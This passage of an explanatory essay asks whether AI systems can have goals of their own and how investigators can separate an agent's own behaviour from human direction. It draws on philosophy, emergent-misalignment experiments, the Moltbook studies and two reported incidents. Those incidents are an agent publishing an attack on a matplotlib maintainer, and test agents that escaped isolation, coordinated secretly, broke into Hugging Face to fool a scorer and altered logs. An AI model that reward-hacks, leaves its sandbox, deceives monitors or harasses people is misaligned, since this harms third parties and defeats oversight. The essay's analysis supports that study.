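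Developers can also find out what a model does by running it, as mathematicians do with the Game of Life. They can train a copy, question it and discard it before any customer sees it. This is a large advantage over Wiener's war machine, whose first real trial might be its last. But this testing covers only the questions developers think to ask. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which a fifth, all for fish, were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

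### What people chose and what they can change

A defender of the instrumental view can fairly say that people made all the important decisions in these cases. The company wrote the weak tests, the CoinRun researchers put the coin by the wall, and Betley and colleagues deliberately trained a model on sabotage. People also decide whether to release a model, and they can retrain it if they dislike what it does.

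The experiments support much of this. Training on more varied levels fixed the CoinRun agent. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a model could learn the unsafe medical advice with less of it spreading to other subjects if they changed only the model's last few layers. Developers can also change what a model learns from bad examples by adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the examples show an assistant following orders. They leave the instruction out after training. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cautions that an effective instruction can be hard to choose in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

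Retraining can also hide a problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on another 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, and it then passed the ordinary tests almost perfectly. When they asked for answers in the format of the original code, 0.41 per cent were still misaligned. That is a great improvement and may be good enough for many purposes, but a developer who ran only the ordinary tests would not have known that any misalignment remained.

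To test inoculation, the same researchers trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous personal details that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without the instruction, most of these models rarely or never said their name was Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31 per cent of the time. With the instruction, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. They also identified as Hitler in a substantial share of answers when told never to adopt an unexpected character, the opposite of what anyone giving that instruction would want.

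The origin claim still holds, because everything in the experiments can be explained by what people wrote, chose and built, and by the ordinary working of computers. But those people now include everyone who wrote the vast amount of text used in training, few of whom knew that they were contributing to a model.

The content claim is false as a general rule. The power to retrain doesn't make it true, since developers retrain a model because it did something they didn't want. The claim is still true of much that trained systems do. For example, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions before it was fine-tuned, and the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code as its trainers wished. The claim can also become true of behaviour that began as an accident. Someone who has read about these experiments could train a model on insecure code to make its medical advice dangerous. The bad advice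 would then be what that person wanted, even if it looked the same as the advice that surprised Betley and colleagues.

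## Could something built by people have ends of its own?

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave advice that none of its trainers wanted, but that doesn't mean the model wanted to give it. A tyre can go flat without anyone or anything wanting it to. To have autonomy of ends, a machine would have to pursue goals of its own, and Samuel thought that no machine could. He told Wiener that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

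This dilemma leaves out the possibility that people's wills are real and also have causes, such as genes and upbringing. Samuel could trace his program's preferences to rules he had written. If that were enough to show that the preferences weren't the program's own, then when a woman becomes a doctor because her parents raised her to admire doctors, her ambition wouldn't be her own either. Samuel needs to explain why being shaped by a designer's plan is different from being shaped by an upbringing.

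### Borrowed meaning

One possible reason to think it could not involves intentionality, the philosopher's word for being about something, as a belief can be about the weather or a map about roads. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, contrasts a man who says he is thirsty with the French sentence "j'ai grand soif". The sentence is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. The man's desire for water has *original* intentionality, which it gets from nobody else. On this view, a chess computer's goal of winning is like the French sentence, because it counts as a goal only because the people who built the computer and play against it treat it as one.

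The American philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that machines have only derived intentionality. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a drinks machine built to take American quarters. Accepting a worthless metal disc is a mistake only because the machine's owner wants quarters. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, so an ordinary drinks machine couldn't tell the two coins apart. If somebody ships the machine to Panama and a local company uses it to collect quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

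Searle could agree with all of this. He and Dennett disagree about whether people are any different.

### A robot with a sleeper inside

Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by lying unconscious in a cooled capsule until 2401. The sleeper can't rely on descendants to look after the capsule for four hundred years, and a fixed shelter couldn't move if somebody wanted to build a motorway through it. The sleeper therefore builds a giant robot and climbs inside. Nobody will be awake to steer, so the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. It must also judge whether alliances are worth joining, because other sleepers' robots may compete for the same supplies.

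The robot exists only to keep the sleeper alive, but it works out subsidiary goals for itself. Some of these may occupy it for a century, and some may be mistakes. Dennett adds that another robot might persuade it to put a different mission ahead of the sleeper's survival.

Until that last step, the robot is a grander version of Samuel's checkers program, which derived its preferences from a goal he had fixed. Unlike the checkers program, which could never stop trying to win, the robot can abandon the purpose its maker built it for. The sleeper would call this a malfunction, and by the sleeper's standard it is one. But a government can also say that something has gone wrong when its spy defects, and that doesn't show that the spy has no loyalties. Dennett stipulates that the robot can change its mission, so the story isn't evidence that anybody could build such a robot. It does show that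 an aim can start with a maker and end up opposed to the maker's.

Someone who believes in original intentionality has to say that the robot never really plans or wants anything, because its states get their meaning only from its job of protecting the sleeper. Dennett replies that people are in the same position. Following Richard Dawkins, he describes human beings as survival machines that natural selection designed to preserve genes. Like the sleeper, genes can't notice danger or move away from it. People's interests can also diverge from those of their genes, as when a couple uses contraception. If the robot's purposes are only derived, then so are ours, and a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. Dennett thinks human purposes are both derived and real, so a robot's purposes could be real too.

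Searle denies that evolution has purposes that organisms could inherit. Writing about biological theories of meaning such as Ruth Millikan's, he argues that Darwin's main achievement was to remove purpose from nature. The heart causes blood to circulate, and calling this its function only expresses our own interest in survival. On his account, an organism has purposes of its own only if it has conscious mental states. A person's wish for a glass of water therefore can't derive from a purpose of natural selection.

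Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He considers this an advantage, because if purposes always came from an earlier purposeful designer, that designer's purposes would need explaining too.

Dennett's view also faces a biological objection. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, points out that human purposes can derive from natural selection only if selection helps to explain why people have them. Elliott Sober argued that selection only eliminates organisms, and so does not explain why the survivors have their traits. Suppose a mutation gives a cat sharper teeth. Her daughter inherits them, while her blunt-toothed son starves. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter's kittens have sharp teeth, and the kittens would have had them even if the son had survived. Karen Neander replied that selection does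 help to explain such traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Nanay accepts that this dispute is unresolved, so the objection shows only that Dennett relies on a contested claim.

Searle is right that evolution doesn't want anything, and this weakens the comparison between genes and the sleeper. But it doesn't support the view that a designer's purposes prevent a machine from having its own. If archaeologists proved that an ancient engineer had designed the first humans to dig canals, people would be astonished, but they would still think they had desires of their own.

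Searle's main objection to thinking computers concerns what running a program can achieve, not who made the computer. He imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a program for answering questions in Chinese. By following its rules for matching symbols, the person gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle infers that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. He argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that creating intentionality artificially would require duplicating the causal powers of the brain. That may be very hard, but an artefact that met this condition would have original intentionality even though people had built it.

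Fred Dretske thought that an artefact might acquire original intentionality by learning. In correspondence that Dennett quotes, he allowed that people could in principle build such an artefact, though not one that had original intentionality from the moment of its creation. The artefact's states would have to get their meaning from what happened to it, not from its engineers' plans. Jerry Fodor objected that no clear moment separates the learning period from what comes after. Many AI systems do have something like that moment, because developers stop adjusting the weights before they release the system. But developers also choose what the system learns from and what counts as success, so it is hard to say how much of the resulting meaning would be independent of them.

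### People made to order

Alfred Mele's zygote argument avoids the dispute about evolution by using a designer with a definite plan. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), he describes a goddess called Diana who lives in a deterministic universe, where the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she works out which fertilised egg will grow into a man who brings it about. She assembles that egg from atoms and places it in a woman called Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up to be reflective and self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, decides a certain action is best and performs it, as Diana planned.

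The argument's first premise is that Ernie does not act freely, because of the way Diana produced him. The second is that no difference between his origin and that of an ordinary person in a deterministic universe is important to freedom. It follows that nobody in such a universe acts freely. Mele doesn't take a side on whether free will is compatible with determinism.

John Martin Fischer rejects the premise about Ernie in *The Zygote Argument Remixed* (2011). An ordinary couple could have produced the same fertilized egg by chance. The child would have grown up the same way and made the same decision for the same reasons. It would be strange if he lost his freedom only because somebody, thirty years earlier, had wanted him to make that decision.

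Many people still feel that Ernie is Diana's instrument, but much of that feeling comes from her knowing enough to plan a single act of his three decades ahead. Nobody who trains an AI system can predict its behaviour that precisely. The researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code, for example, didn't foresee what it would say about hitmen. The more a system's behaviour departs from what its designers wanted, the less it resembles Ernie's. But that doesn't make the behaviour the system's own, since nobody chooses the numbers a lottery drum produces, and the drum doesn't choose them either.

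The zygote argument is also about freedom, which requires more than having ends. Even someone sure that Ernie is unfree would find it hard to deny that he wants something and has thought about how to get it.

On Harry Frankfurt's account, a desire is fully a person's own if the person also wants to act on it, whatever the desire's origin. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he compares addicts who crave the same drug. An unwilling addict wants the craving not to move him, so when he gives in, he acts on a desire he doesn't regard as his own. A willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt calls an addict a wanton if he doesn't care whether the craving moves him.

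This account allows a designed thing to have ends of its own, but only if it has a good deal of internal organisation. The CoinRun agent kept running to the right-hand wall, but nothing in the experiment suggests it could approve or disapprove of doing so. If it had desires at all, it was a wanton. The same is true of Samuel's program. Dennett's robot comes closer, because Dennett supposes it can monitor its own states and report what it takes them to mean.

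Gary Watson objected to the account in *Free Agency* (1975), asking why a desire about a desire should have any special authority, since it is only one more desire. Mele objected that it also matters how a person came to have their desires. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagines an easygoing philosopher, Beth, whose dean wants her to publish more. The dean has brainwashers secretly give her the values of Ann, a colleague who lives for her work. Beth's desires are now as well ordered as Ann's, but they seem less her own, because the brainwashers overrode values she already had.

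Mele's objection is a good one for people but applies less easily to a new machine, which has no earlier values for anyone to override. It would apply better to retraining. If a machine ever had values of its own, changing them without its agreement would resemble what the dean did to Beth.

### What it takes to act

Philosophers who write about computers have mostly asked whether they can be moral agents, which is a more demanding question than whether they can have goals. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, takes five conditions from contemporary action theory. Behaviour counts as an action, and is open to moral judgement, only if it meets all of them:

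1. The agent has an internal state made up of mental states such as beliefs and desires, including an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on someone or something that it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks that computers can meet the last four conditions. For example, changes inside a computer may cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine and harms a patient. But she denies that computers have mental states, and says that even if they did, they would lack an intending to act. She gives the example of two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Each sees a gun at hand, but only John shoots her, because only he forms an intending to act. Johnson thinks this intending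 comes from his freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious.

Some people reply that a computer whose behaviour isn't fully determined might be free too. Johnson answers that we can't know whether its freedom would resemble human freedom in the way that matters morally. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers can never be independent moral agents, because it leaves open the possibility that their freedom is like ours.

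Her condition also brings back Samuel's dilemma. If determinism is true, earlier causes fixed John's decision too, and he may fail the same test. Tollon makes a related complaint in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, that the moral sense of "autonomy" needlessly brings in the free-will debate, which people would have to settle before they could say anything about machines.

Johnson is more persuasive about what computers get from people. She describes a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. It explodes without anybody's help, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. Yet their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off. She says the same of a program that plants worms in other people's computers and gradually learns better ways to break in, since its programmer designed it to learn that way. Both examples support the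 origin claim. But the landmine has nothing that could count as a goal, and the program keeps the goal its programmer gave it, so we can't learn much from either about a machine like the sleeper's robot, which can take up a different goal.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004) set a much lower standard in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They require an agent to be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without an outside prompt; and adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. On their account, an agent whose actions can cause moral good or harm is a moral agent, whether or not it has a mind.

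Floridi and Sanders add that the answer depends on the level of description, meaning which features an observer chooses to consider. To someone who watches only the games, Samuel's program is adaptable, because after practice it plays the same position differently. Someone who reads the whole program sees a single learning rule that never changes, so at that level the program isn't adaptable.

Johnson objects that levels which separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to moral agency. The objection is fair when we are asking who should answer for the behaviour, but less convincing when we are asking whether the machine has goals, since we can often tell what a person wants without knowing anything about their parents.

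The standard is so low that a heating controller that learns when a family gets up could meet all three requirements. By this standard, it would be a moral agent if letting a frail grandparent get cold counts as a harm. But that wouldn't show that the controller cares whether anybody is warm, or has any other end of its own. Floridi and Sanders deliberately left such questions out of their definition.

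They and Johnson could agree on every fact about the controller and still disagree about what to call it. Johnson changed her own wording within two years. According to Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Johnson and Thomas Powers argued in 2004 that a speed bump is a moral agent and a pothole is not, because only the speed bump was designed to slow cars. They said they used the term for practical reasons, and they left the responsibility with people. In 2006 Johnson still held that designers give artefacts a kind of intentionality, but she no longer called artefacts moral agents.

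Brey thinks we should judge a concept by whether it brings out important features of a thing without obscuring others. He objects to calling artefacts moral agents because this hides the differences between them and people, so he calls them "moral factors" instead. He thinks some future robots may be able to deliberate about right and wrong, but will probably still lack other important features of human agents.

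### Tool or agent

The same disagreement now takes place in public. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on *The Daily Show* that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". He argued that it is the first technology able to make decisions and invent new ideas by itself, and warned that it might take power away from people. Margaryan (2025) quotes and rejects this remark in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intentionality, adjusts its own conduct and reflects on itself, and she says that machines can't currently do these things.

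Harari's reason doesn't distinguish AI as sharply as he suggests. Samuel's checkers program was choosing moves in 1955 that he had not thought of, and nobody needed to call it an agent in any strong sense. A technology can also take power away from people without having ends of its own, as the Skolt herders found with their snowmobiles.

Margaryan's claim is hard to assess because her conditions can mean different things. If forethought means making a plan, and adjusting one's conduct means revising the plan when a step fails, some AI systems already do both. If the conditions require conscious awareness, there is no agreed way to test a machine for it. Margaryan also says that AI *should* remain under human control and serve human purposes, but someone who thought AI was in danger of becoming an agent could agree with that recommendation.

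Pope Leo XIV has called AI "above all else a tool". Reilly (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More*, explains that the Pope was opposing exaggerated claims that AI could rival human beings and reminding people that they are responsible for how they design and use it. Reilly accepts the description but worries that it may have the opposite effect. People rarely think of hammers or vacuum cleaners as good or bad in themselves, so companies that call AI a tool may escape judgement for what they have made. Whether calling AI a tool makes people take more or less responsibility is an empirical question that neither argument settles.

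Other parts of the dispute are empirical too. Researchers can investigate whether a system makes plans, whether it adopts aims nobody gave it, and whether it keeps pursuing them after its operators tell it to stop. People will still have to decide whether those findings are enough to call the system an "agent". If an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, some AI systems qualify, and so does a route planner. If an agent must endorse its own goals, as Frankfurt's account suggests, or be conscious, as Searle's suggests, far fewer things will qualify, and we may not be able to tell which.

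On Searle's view, whether a system is conscious doesn't depend on how we define the word, just as a person in pain is in pain whatever anyone calls it. Choosing a definition doesn't settle how freedom relates to determinism either, and an experiment on a computer is unlikely to.

Something can be both a tool and an agent. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs over many generations for the urge to herd, and farmers use the dogs as tools for moving sheep. But a sheepdog plainly wants to herd, and it will round up ducks or children if it has no sheep. The breeders' purposes explain why the dog has this desire, but the desire is still the dog's own. However, breeders started with animals that already had desires, and nobody has yet shown that engineers can produce a desire in something that had none.

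## How can investigators tell a system's own behaviour from human direction?

Someone who sees only a sheepdog circling a flock can't tell whether it is following its own urge or a distant shepherd's whistle. People who investigate AI agents have the same difficulty, often with less evidence. They may have only a post under an account's name, or a list of commands that a computer received.

Asking whether an agent "did it by itself" combines several questions. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) distinguish three questions about cyberattacks by states: which state's system carried out the attack, who deployed the system, and who commanded the deployment. They point out that answering one does not answer the others. For Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, they consider the technical evidence of origin strong, but no public record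 names the unit or commander who authorised it.

With AI agents, it helps to ask specifically whether anybody directed the particular act, because a person can launch an agent without knowing what it will do next. Direction also comes in degrees. An owner might type "publish this now", or might have written a general instruction weeks earlier that made the act likely. An investigator who finds no direct order still hasn't ruled out a general instruction of this kind.

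### Timing on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, accounts claimed to be conscious, preached a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread quickly, and many people took them as evidence that machines had begun to develop ideas of their own.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of the agents' behaviour on Moltbook came from people. It was hard to tell even which system had written a post. Li reports that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and that an unsecured database had let people post as any agent.

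Li's method relies on how the agents worked. Most ran on OpenClaw, a free program that wakes an agent at set intervals, which for Moltbook were at least four hours apart. The agent reads the site, decides whether to post, and goes dormant again. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who kept prompting it would break the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

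coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

The standard deviation measures how far the intervals typically lie from their mean. Suppose one agent's posts are 30, 30, 31 and 29 minutes apart, and another's are 5, 90, 2 and 23 minutes apart. Both means are 30 minutes, but the standard deviation is about 0.7 minutes for the first agent and about 36 for the second. Dividing each standard deviation by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.02 for the first agent and about 1.2 for the second.

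Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days, and calculated the coefficient from the posts of the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. Of these agents, Li classed the 15.3 per cent with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the other 29.9 per cent undecided. The autonomous group makes up less than 3 per cent of all the agents in the data.

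### What regular timing shows

An agent can follow OpenClaw's routine exactly and still miss the threshold for autonomy, because it doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If it posts with the same probability *p* at each waking, its coefficient will settle at √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time would score about 0.71, in the undecided range. To score below 0.5, an agent would need to post at more than three-quarters of its wakings. Li's 15.3 per cent could therefore be too low.

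A steady probability can't push the coefficient above 1, so something else must explain the human-influenced group, such as bursts of posts separated by long silences. An owner would produce that pattern by prompting the agent in the evenings, or by never prompting it but running it on a laptop that he shuts at night.

Agents in the autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours wakes only six times a day. If it posted twice each time it woke, its intervals would alternate between very short and very long, and its coefficient would be high. Many of these agents were presumably waking more often, on a schedule that a person probably set.

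Regular timing is weak evidence of whether a system is acting on its own, as Li's own findings on bot farming show. Four accounts produced 131,399 comments, about a third of those in the main sample, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers from this precision that people were running the accounts with scripts, which is very plausible. But Li then treats machine-like timing as a sign of autonomy in one part of the study and of human manipulation in another.

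Regular timing is decent evidence that nobody was prompting an agent post by post, but not that the agent's goals were its own. An owner could write in the agent's personality file that it is a prophet, then leave it alone. The agent would post a sermon every four hours and count as autonomous because its timing was regular. Another owner might press a button at irregular times to make her agent post, without ever suggesting a subject. Her agent would count as human-influenced, even though it had chosen everything it wrote.

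Li acknowledges that the study has no posts known to be prompted or unprompted on which to test the classification. The other signs of human involvement that Li examined, such as promotional language, had almost no statistical association with timing. Li takes this to mean that these signs and timing measure different things. That may be right, but it also means that the other signs don't corroborate the timing.

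### The shutdown and the famous posts

Much therefore depends on a check that Li calls a natural experiment. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, until 3 February. (Li gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start, but only the later date fits a 44-hour outage.) The site cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that the classification identified the agents that people were operating.

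But every agent needed a person to reconnect it. A quick return shows that the owner was paying attention, not that the owner wrote the posts. Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February, and says this happened because regular agents needed no reconnection and resumed before the human operators did. That contradicts the explanation of the first result.

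The check would also be circular if the outage counted as an interval. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap while the site is down. Over twenty intervals, its coefficient of variation would be about 1.45, so the agent would look human-influenced despite its regular schedule.

Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six subjects that had gone viral, and found that none of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with accounts with irregular timing. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the undecided range, but such posts fell from 0.43 per cent of the total before the breach to 0.06 per cent afterwards, which Li takes as a sign that they had depended on people. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's instruction file, which included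 a suggestion to share something they had helped their human with. The evidence on claims about secret languages was mixed.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the six first accounts had a timing class. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would have about a 51 per cent chance (0.847 to the fourth power) of including no autonomous ones. The falls after the restart are also hard to interpret, since internet crazes fade on their own. In addition, "my human" fell 3.9-fold, further than Crustafarianism, consciousness or cryptocurrency, even though Li attributes the phrase to the site's suggestions and not to owners' prompting.

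The study's best-supported explanation is for the origin of the phrase "my human", which appears in a document that the agents read. Li gives good reasons to doubt that the famous posts were spontaneous, but doesn't show that people wrote or ordered them. Those doubts are still useful, because the people who shared the screenshots were making the extraordinary claim.

### What "spontaneously" can mean

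*Agents in the Wild*, a study by Zhang, Mei and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes the same site very differently. The researchers examined nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. According to the abstract, agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. The researchers counted 50 communities devoted to religion, with a deity and sacred texts.

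"Spontaneously" could mean that no researcher gave the agents roles to play, that no owner asked for a religion, or that the idea did not come from the models' training text. The study supports the first meaning but can't support the second, because its poster reports no test for human prompting. As for the third, a model trained on text about thousands of churches needs little prompting to describe another, and Zhang and colleagues ask whether the agents' institutions reflect genuine coordination or merely reproduce patterns from training.

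Zhang and colleagues' other results suggest that the agents formed less of a society than the list of institutions implies. Only 4.1 per cent of interacting pairs were reciprocal, and 47.3 per cent of communities lasted less than an hour. Li also found very little reciprocity. The two studies also agree about the manifestos that alarmed people most, since Zhang and colleagues classed just 0.47 per cent of posts as anti-human. Many agents writing separately on a popular theme would produce this pattern, whether the theme came from their owners, the site or their training.

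### The agent that attacked a programmer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, turned it down. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him, an exchange Willison (2026) described at the time in *12th February 2026*. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents weren't welcome.

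Willison thought the code was clearly AI-generated, and noticed that the account's profile had the crustacean emoji popular among OpenClaw users. This is reasonable evidence that an AI system was involved, but much weaker evidence that nobody had asked for the blog post, because an annoyed owner could have told the agent to write it. 404 Media cautiously called the author an "alleged AI agent".

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched it between several AI models. He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared, and he apologised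 to Shambaugh.

His statement is evidence that a person deployed the agent, though an anonymous statement can't prove it. It also makes it harder to identify which system acted, because investigators can't tell from the account's name which of several models wrote the post. They have to rely largely on his word about whether anyone directed the attack. He had an obvious reason to deny ordering it, though he could also have stayed silent. The agent's message history and configuration files would be much better evidence.

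Even if his denial is true, it rules out only a specific order. A standing instruction to answer critics forcefully, for example, would also have been a kind of direction. He wanted to see what an unsupervised agent would do, whatever that was, so the outcome gave him what he wanted even though he had hoped for useful code.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, it concluded that its agents were probably responsible and informed Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

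The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model tries to break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they messaged each other and got online through a shared internal service meant to supply software packages. They entered Hugging Face's systems by using login details that people had left exposed on the internet and by exploiting weaknesses in the company's software.

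OpenAI invited three outside investigators to examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

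Investigators could therefore say which systems had acted and who had deployed them. They also had good evidence that nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack. The agents had been instructed to use only the flaw specified for each task, and warned that they would fail if they used another method.

The agents received orders from one another. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. In METR's random sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work traceable to this coordinator. METR notes that agents may have treated such messages as instructions. An agent that attacked Hugging Face may therefore have been following another agent's directions rather than acting on its own initiative or on a person's orders. Such an agent doesn't clearly fit either of Li's two categories, autonomous and human-influenced.

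### What the agents were after

Both reports discuss the agents' motives. Here, "motive" means the purpose recorded for an action in the agents' records. This leaves open whether the agents had desires in any of the senses that Searle and Frankfurt cared about.

OpenAI describes the incident as reward hacking. It says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions, and inferred that Hugging Face might have some. METR thinks the main aim was to learn how the test's scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But from reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any answer obtained by forbidden means. They hoped data on Hugging Face would help them fool the scorer.

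METR's explanation fits most of the attack better, because agents that could already generate the answers had little reason to steal them. Greenblatt (2026) says that agents most often said they joined to learn about the scorer. Some gave other reasons, including finding solutions to particular tasks, so OpenAI's explanation is probably right about a minority of agents.

The agents spent days trying to get around a scoring check that did not exist. METR says that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. In the earlier example, by contrast, the policy that passed weak tests without finishing the work exploited tests that somebody was running.

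Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing, in order to gather information for the rest. Nobody had assigned them the aim of helping strangers to cheat, but this is limited evidence that they had a goal of their own. Many of the agents that volunteered already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they had little to lose, and one agent abandoned such an experiment after weighing the risk to its own task. OpenAI also says that it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that the habit spread to unofficial channels. If so, training explains why the agents were disposed to help each other, though it led to an aim that no one had given them.

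### How good the evidence is

METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of individual agents. The records included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The investigators could therefore read the reasons an agent gave before it acted, as well as any explanation it offered afterwards. The reasons in the chain of thought may be incomplete, because a model does not necessarily write down everything that influences it.

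Three people with six days on site could not read all this, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR says these assistants made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR did not catch any of them lying, but isn't confident that it would have.

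Some agents had also tampered with the evidence by making a record show one command while the computer ran another. METR found signs of this in at least 96 of the records. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs METR found in records from OpenAI, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

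OpenAI's best evidence about the causes of the agents' behaviour doesn't depend on what the agents wrote. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in many attempts, and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which strongly suggests that being stuck led agents to look for a way round the rules. OpenAI also found cases in which training had rewarded agents for going beyond the limits set for them, and this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

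After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. When it added the instructions and software that its customers' versions use, the rate of attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that people's choices strongly affected how likely an attack was, even though no one chose the attack. OpenAI has an interest in this result, because it reassures customers, and it describes some of the experiments as preliminary. But changing the instructions and rerunning the agents measures human influence better than looking for traces of it afterwards.

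### Misconfigured tests

Companies sometimes blame an incident during testing on misconfiguration, meaning that somebody set up the test wrongly. This can fully explain the incident. Suppose a company tells an agent to break into a practice server, but a technician mistypes the address and enters that of a real firm's server. The agent follows its instructions and breaks into the wrong server, and correcting the address prevents a repeat.

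Suppose instead that the technician types the right address but leaves a connection to the internet open. The agent has instructions to stay on the practice server, but it goes through the connection anyway. The technician's mistake explains how the agent was able to leave, but it doesn't explain why the agent went against its instructions. A company could call both cases misconfiguration, so an investigator needs to see the agent's instructions as well as the network settings.

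Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI unintentionally ran something close to a test of this distinction. In early July, agents crashed the internal software service through heavy use, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the route they had used, restricted what agents could request from the service, and replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased their messages. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different way to leave messages and were getting onto the internet through another flaw.

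Correcting the faulty setting should have been enough if it had been the whole problem. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But the agents may not have come up with the idea afresh the second time. OpenAI says that the research model had trained during the weeks when an earlier message board and internet access were available, so it could have learned to look for them.

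METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, so one company's settings can't explain every such case. Investigators also have to decide which incidents are connected. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that other incidents, involving Britain's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

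### Records that can settle the question

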